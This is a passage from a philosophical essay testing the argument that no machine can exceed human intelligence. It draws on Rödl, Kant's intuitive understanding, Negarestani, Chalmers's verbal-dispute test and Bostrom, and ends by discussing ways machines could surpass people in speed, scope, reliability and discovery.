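More speed wouldn't remove this limit, because a faster mind of the same sort would only invent reasons faster. A large group of copies might do better, since they could run experiments on one another and share the results. But each copy would then learn its own reasons as it might learn a stranger's. The definition requires a thinker to be aware of its judgements as its own, and the imagined agent has this awareness without help. Its advantage is therefore close to a difference in kind, and it lies in the relation that the definition identifies with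 intelligence.

The agent and Ana do share a standard, as the defender says, but so do a beginner and a champion at chess, and the champion is still better. Premise 2 is plausible if it says only that a being either counts as a rational thinker or doesn't. It then gives all rational thinkers equal status, which may matter a good deal. A judge owes reasons to the person she sentences even if she is much cleverer than he is, and a machine might owe us reasons in the same way. But Rawls did not conclude from everyone's equal claim to justice that everyone has an equally good sense of justice.

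Even if a being either has rational self-relation or lacks it, there might be a further threshold, among beings that have it, that some machines could pass and people could not. Similarly, a driving licence and a licence to fly an airliner are both all-or-nothing, but many people who hold the first do not hold the second. The ceiling argument needs premise 4 to rule out such a threshold.

### Is every thought open to every thinker?

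Rödl's case for something like premise 4 starts from the difference between judgement and the senses. Eyes respond to light but not to sound, so sight has a limited subject matter. Judgement has no such limit, because naming something that supposedly lies outside it already involves making a judgement about that thing. Thielke's review of *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* quotes Rödl's conclusion that "the object of judging is everything".

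This shows at most that no subject is closed to judgement as such. It doesn't follow that every individual who can judge can understand every subject. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds can correct their mistakes and give reasons, but by stipulation they can never understand Maxwell's equations. They therefore meet the definition of intelligence, but premise 4 is false of them.

Rödl would object to describing our power to judge as having built-in limits. He says the idea of a natural power to know "yields gibberish". His concern seems to be that if a judgement's validity depended on our evolved nature, it would not be a judgement about how things really are. But a thinker's nature can limit which truths it reaches without affecting whether they are true. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show a nine-digit answer, but that limit has no bearing on whether 7 + 5 = 12, which is correct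 whatever machine works it out.

Ellis's *Kant and Rödl on the Identity of Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* defends a more cautious Kantian view, on which self-consciousness and objectivity are identical only in a formal sense. Someone who takes this view can agree that all thinking about objects has a certain form and still deny that we can know everything. Davidson's translation argument and the universality argument support premise 4 in other ways, but neither shows that people could learn every explanation another mind might have.

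### Kant's intuitive understanding

Kant himself described a mind that would know more than any human could. *Critique of Judgment* (1790) describes human understanding as discursive, which means that it works with general concepts and depends on the senses for particular things. The concept of an oak leaf doesn't tell us how many lobes the next leaf will have, so we need to look. For us, it is partly luck that nature's variety fits our concepts well enough for us to discover laws.

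An intuitive understanding would know real things directly, without working from the general to the particular or receiving its objects from outside. A novelist knows her characters in a slightly similar way. If she decides that her detective has a limp, she doesn't have to examine him to find out. Unlike an intuitive understanding, though, she can forget what she decided, and she learns nothing about real detectives by deciding it.

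Kant drew two conclusions about such a mind. The first is that it would not distinguish the possible from the actual. People need the distinction because they can have a concept of something that doesn't exist. For example, Ana could think about a wedding on the 14th even though there wasn't one. An intuitive understanding would have no concepts of this kind, so it would know only actual things.

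The second concerns duty. Moral laws appear to us as commands because we often fail to do what we ought to do. In a world where reason alone governed what happened, there would be no difference between what ought to happen and what does, so a being in that world would not need the word "ought".

This creates a problem for anyone who combines Kant's idea with the definition of intelligence as rational self-relation. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant described a mind whose self-consciousness would itself supply its objects, so it seems to relate to itself. But it could never be wrong or be asked to correct anything, so it's hard to see how it could be answerable to reasons. If it nevertheless has rational self-relation, its form of that relation gives it knowledge we can't have, and premise 4 is false. If it lacks rational self-relation, the ceiling argument survives, but only because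 the definition of intelligence excludes a mind that Kant considered "higher than" ours.

Kant doesn't claim that any such mind exists. He says we can conceive of it only negatively, as an understanding that isn't discursive, and he uses it mainly to show that ours is only one possible kind. Later in §77 he adds that he needs to show only that the idea contains no contradiction, which for him isn't enough to show that something is really possible. The intuitive understanding therefore doesn't refute premise 4, but it means a defender can't treat the premise as obvious.

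Hegel thought Kant had found the true idea of reason here and then refused to accept it. In an 1817 essay, Goethe suggested that people might come to share this way of knowing by studying nature closely. If either is right, humans can attain the higher understanding, which would support the ceiling argument.

One of Kant's claims about human limits now looks doubtful. He wrote that it would be absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain, without assuming any purpose, how even a blade of grass is produced. Since Darwin, biologists have explained a great deal about how grasses evolved and how they grow. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is the kind of explanation Kant had in mind, but the case is a reason to be wary of claims about what people will never understand.

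The intuitive understanding is a poor model for a future AI system, because a machine that learns from text or cameras receives its material from outside, as we do, and has to find patterns that fit it. Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* also allows for a less extreme case, a being that receives information through the senses but not in the form of space and time. An artificial mind organised like this would be closer to us than an intuitive understanding, yet it might still have experiences that no human could have. It might nevertheless be able to explain its discoveries to us, since people can describe spaces of many dimensions that they can't picture.

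### Revising the human form

Negarestani agrees with Kant that the structure of our minds affects what we can know, but he thinks we can change much of that structure. It includes our nervous systems, our languages, the ways scientists build theories, and even economic and political arrangements. Once people know which of these are accidental, they can investigate how alternatives would change our abilities, and engineers could then build systems that enhance or replace the existing structures. For example, people can say only one word at a time, but perhaps a mind with a different language could convey a whole network of reasons at once.

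In an essay for the art journal e-flux, Negarestani describes AGI as part of this project. He thinks a mind can use its own ability to think as raw material for making a different mind. He writes that thought's vocation is to break away from its evolutionary heritage, which first requires understanding that heritage. On this view, rational self-relation includes the ability to go beyond one's present form, so it would be strange to use it as proof that nothing can go beyond us.

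Negarestani accepts that a machine modelled on us could be "better than us". But he doesn't think it would go beyond the human, because for him being human means being able to revise what one is. AGI would therefore continue the human project. This makes it almost impossible for anything to exceed the human, but only because the word "human" now covers whatever exceeds us. The claim that machines exceed human cognitive abilities is about the abilities people have now, and Negarestani's view allows machines to exceed those.

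Negarestani's view also changes the meaning of "in principle" in premise 4. If people may replace any part of their minds, perhaps they can eventually understand anything. But a dog could also understand calculus if someone replaced enough of its brain. Negarestani can answer that people, unlike dogs, can plan and carry out such changes themselves. That difference is important, but it leaves open how far the changes could go, whether the person who understood the new idea would still be the one who had wanted to, and whether people could keep up with a machine that was better at revising itself.

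The philosopher Nick Land, an early influence on Negarestani, expects artificial minds to go beyond what people can comprehend. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, defends Land and quotes his prediction of "a becoming inhuman of cognition". Negarestani dismisses the idea of unbounded superintelligence as a myth and complains that its supporters haven't explained what makes something intelligent. Part of what seems to be a complete disagreement may be about what words mean.

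### Without the word "intelligence"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposed a test for such cases. We ban the disputed word and ask whether the two sides still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If they don't, they were arguing only about the word. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the far side. People can argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they all agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it and never gets behind its back. Without the words "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

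Suppose one person accepts the ceiling argument and another expects a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If neither may use the word "intelligence", each has to say specifically what they expect.

| Question | Defender of the ceiling argument | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine prove theorems and diagnose illnesses far better than anyone? | Yes | Yes |
| Could people, given enough time and help, understand everything the machine understands? | Yes | Perhaps not |
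| Would the machine still owe people reasons for what it did to them? | Yes | Possibly |

The first row shows that much of their dispute is verbal, since they may disagree about whether the machine is "more intelligent" yet expect the same results from it. The second row contains a real disagreement, about premise 4. We could look for evidence by seeing whether experts eventually understand what a machine has discovered, but a single success would prove little, and a failure might only mean that the experts needed more time. The third row is a moral question, which two people might answer differently even if they agreed on everything a machine could do.

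The same test helps with a disagreement about danger. Moynihan notes that Bostrom defines intelligence as instrumental reasoning, the capacity to find good ways to reach a goal. Bostrom argues that almost any level of this capacity could be combined with almost any goal. Negarestani, by contrast, thinks a machine with concepts and autonomy would be able to correct its ideals by exchanging reasons with others. Le takes him to conclude that we need not fear a malevolent AGI.

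These views are compatible if we stop calling both abilities "intelligence". One system could be excellent at reaching its goals but unable to question them, while another could do both. The remaining question is which of these abilities the machines people actually build will have. Good planning in the real world may require a system to question its goals, but Bostrom's definition doesn't assume this and Negarestani's doesn't prove it. A system that can question a goal also won't necessarily give it up. People have argued at length about their aims with others who disagreed, and still gone on to do terrible things.

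A purely verbal dispute can still have practical effects. If a law banned "superintelligence" and a court defined the word by rational self-relation, a company could argue that its system was exempt because it wasn't aware of its judgements as its own, even though it might be just as dangerous as a system with that awareness. A law that described what the system could do would avoid this problem.

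### Speed, scope, reliability and discovery

The definition excludes from intelligence anything that lacks rational self-relation, however capable that thing is. It rules out a higher kind of intelligence only when combined with premise 4. Even someone who accepts the whole ceiling argument can expect machines to exceed people in at least four ways.

The self-relation definition most obviously leaves room for greater speed. A machine that resolved a conflict between two beliefs in a thousandth of a second would have the same relation to its beliefs as Ana has to hers, though she took several minutes. The definition leaves just as much room for greater scope. Someone who has never left her village and someone who has mastered ten sciences may both be fully answerable for what they think, but the second can answer far more questions. A machine could have the same relation to its judgements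 in every field that people have studied.

Reliability can determine which kinds of reasoning a mind can carry out at all. A thinker that makes an independent mistake in one step out of 100 has only about a one in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step proof without an error. If it makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000, the chance is about 90%. People improve their odds by checking their work and asking colleagues to check it, but a more reliable thinker could attempt much longer arguments before it needed help.

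The ceiling argument leaves the most room for machines to exceed us in discovery. Under premise 4, every thought is open to us in principle, but a machine could still have it first. Many physics students can follow general relativity, but hardly any of them could have invented it. A machine might make every important discovery from some date onwards and explain each one clearly enough for people to understand it. The ceiling argument could still be sound in that case.
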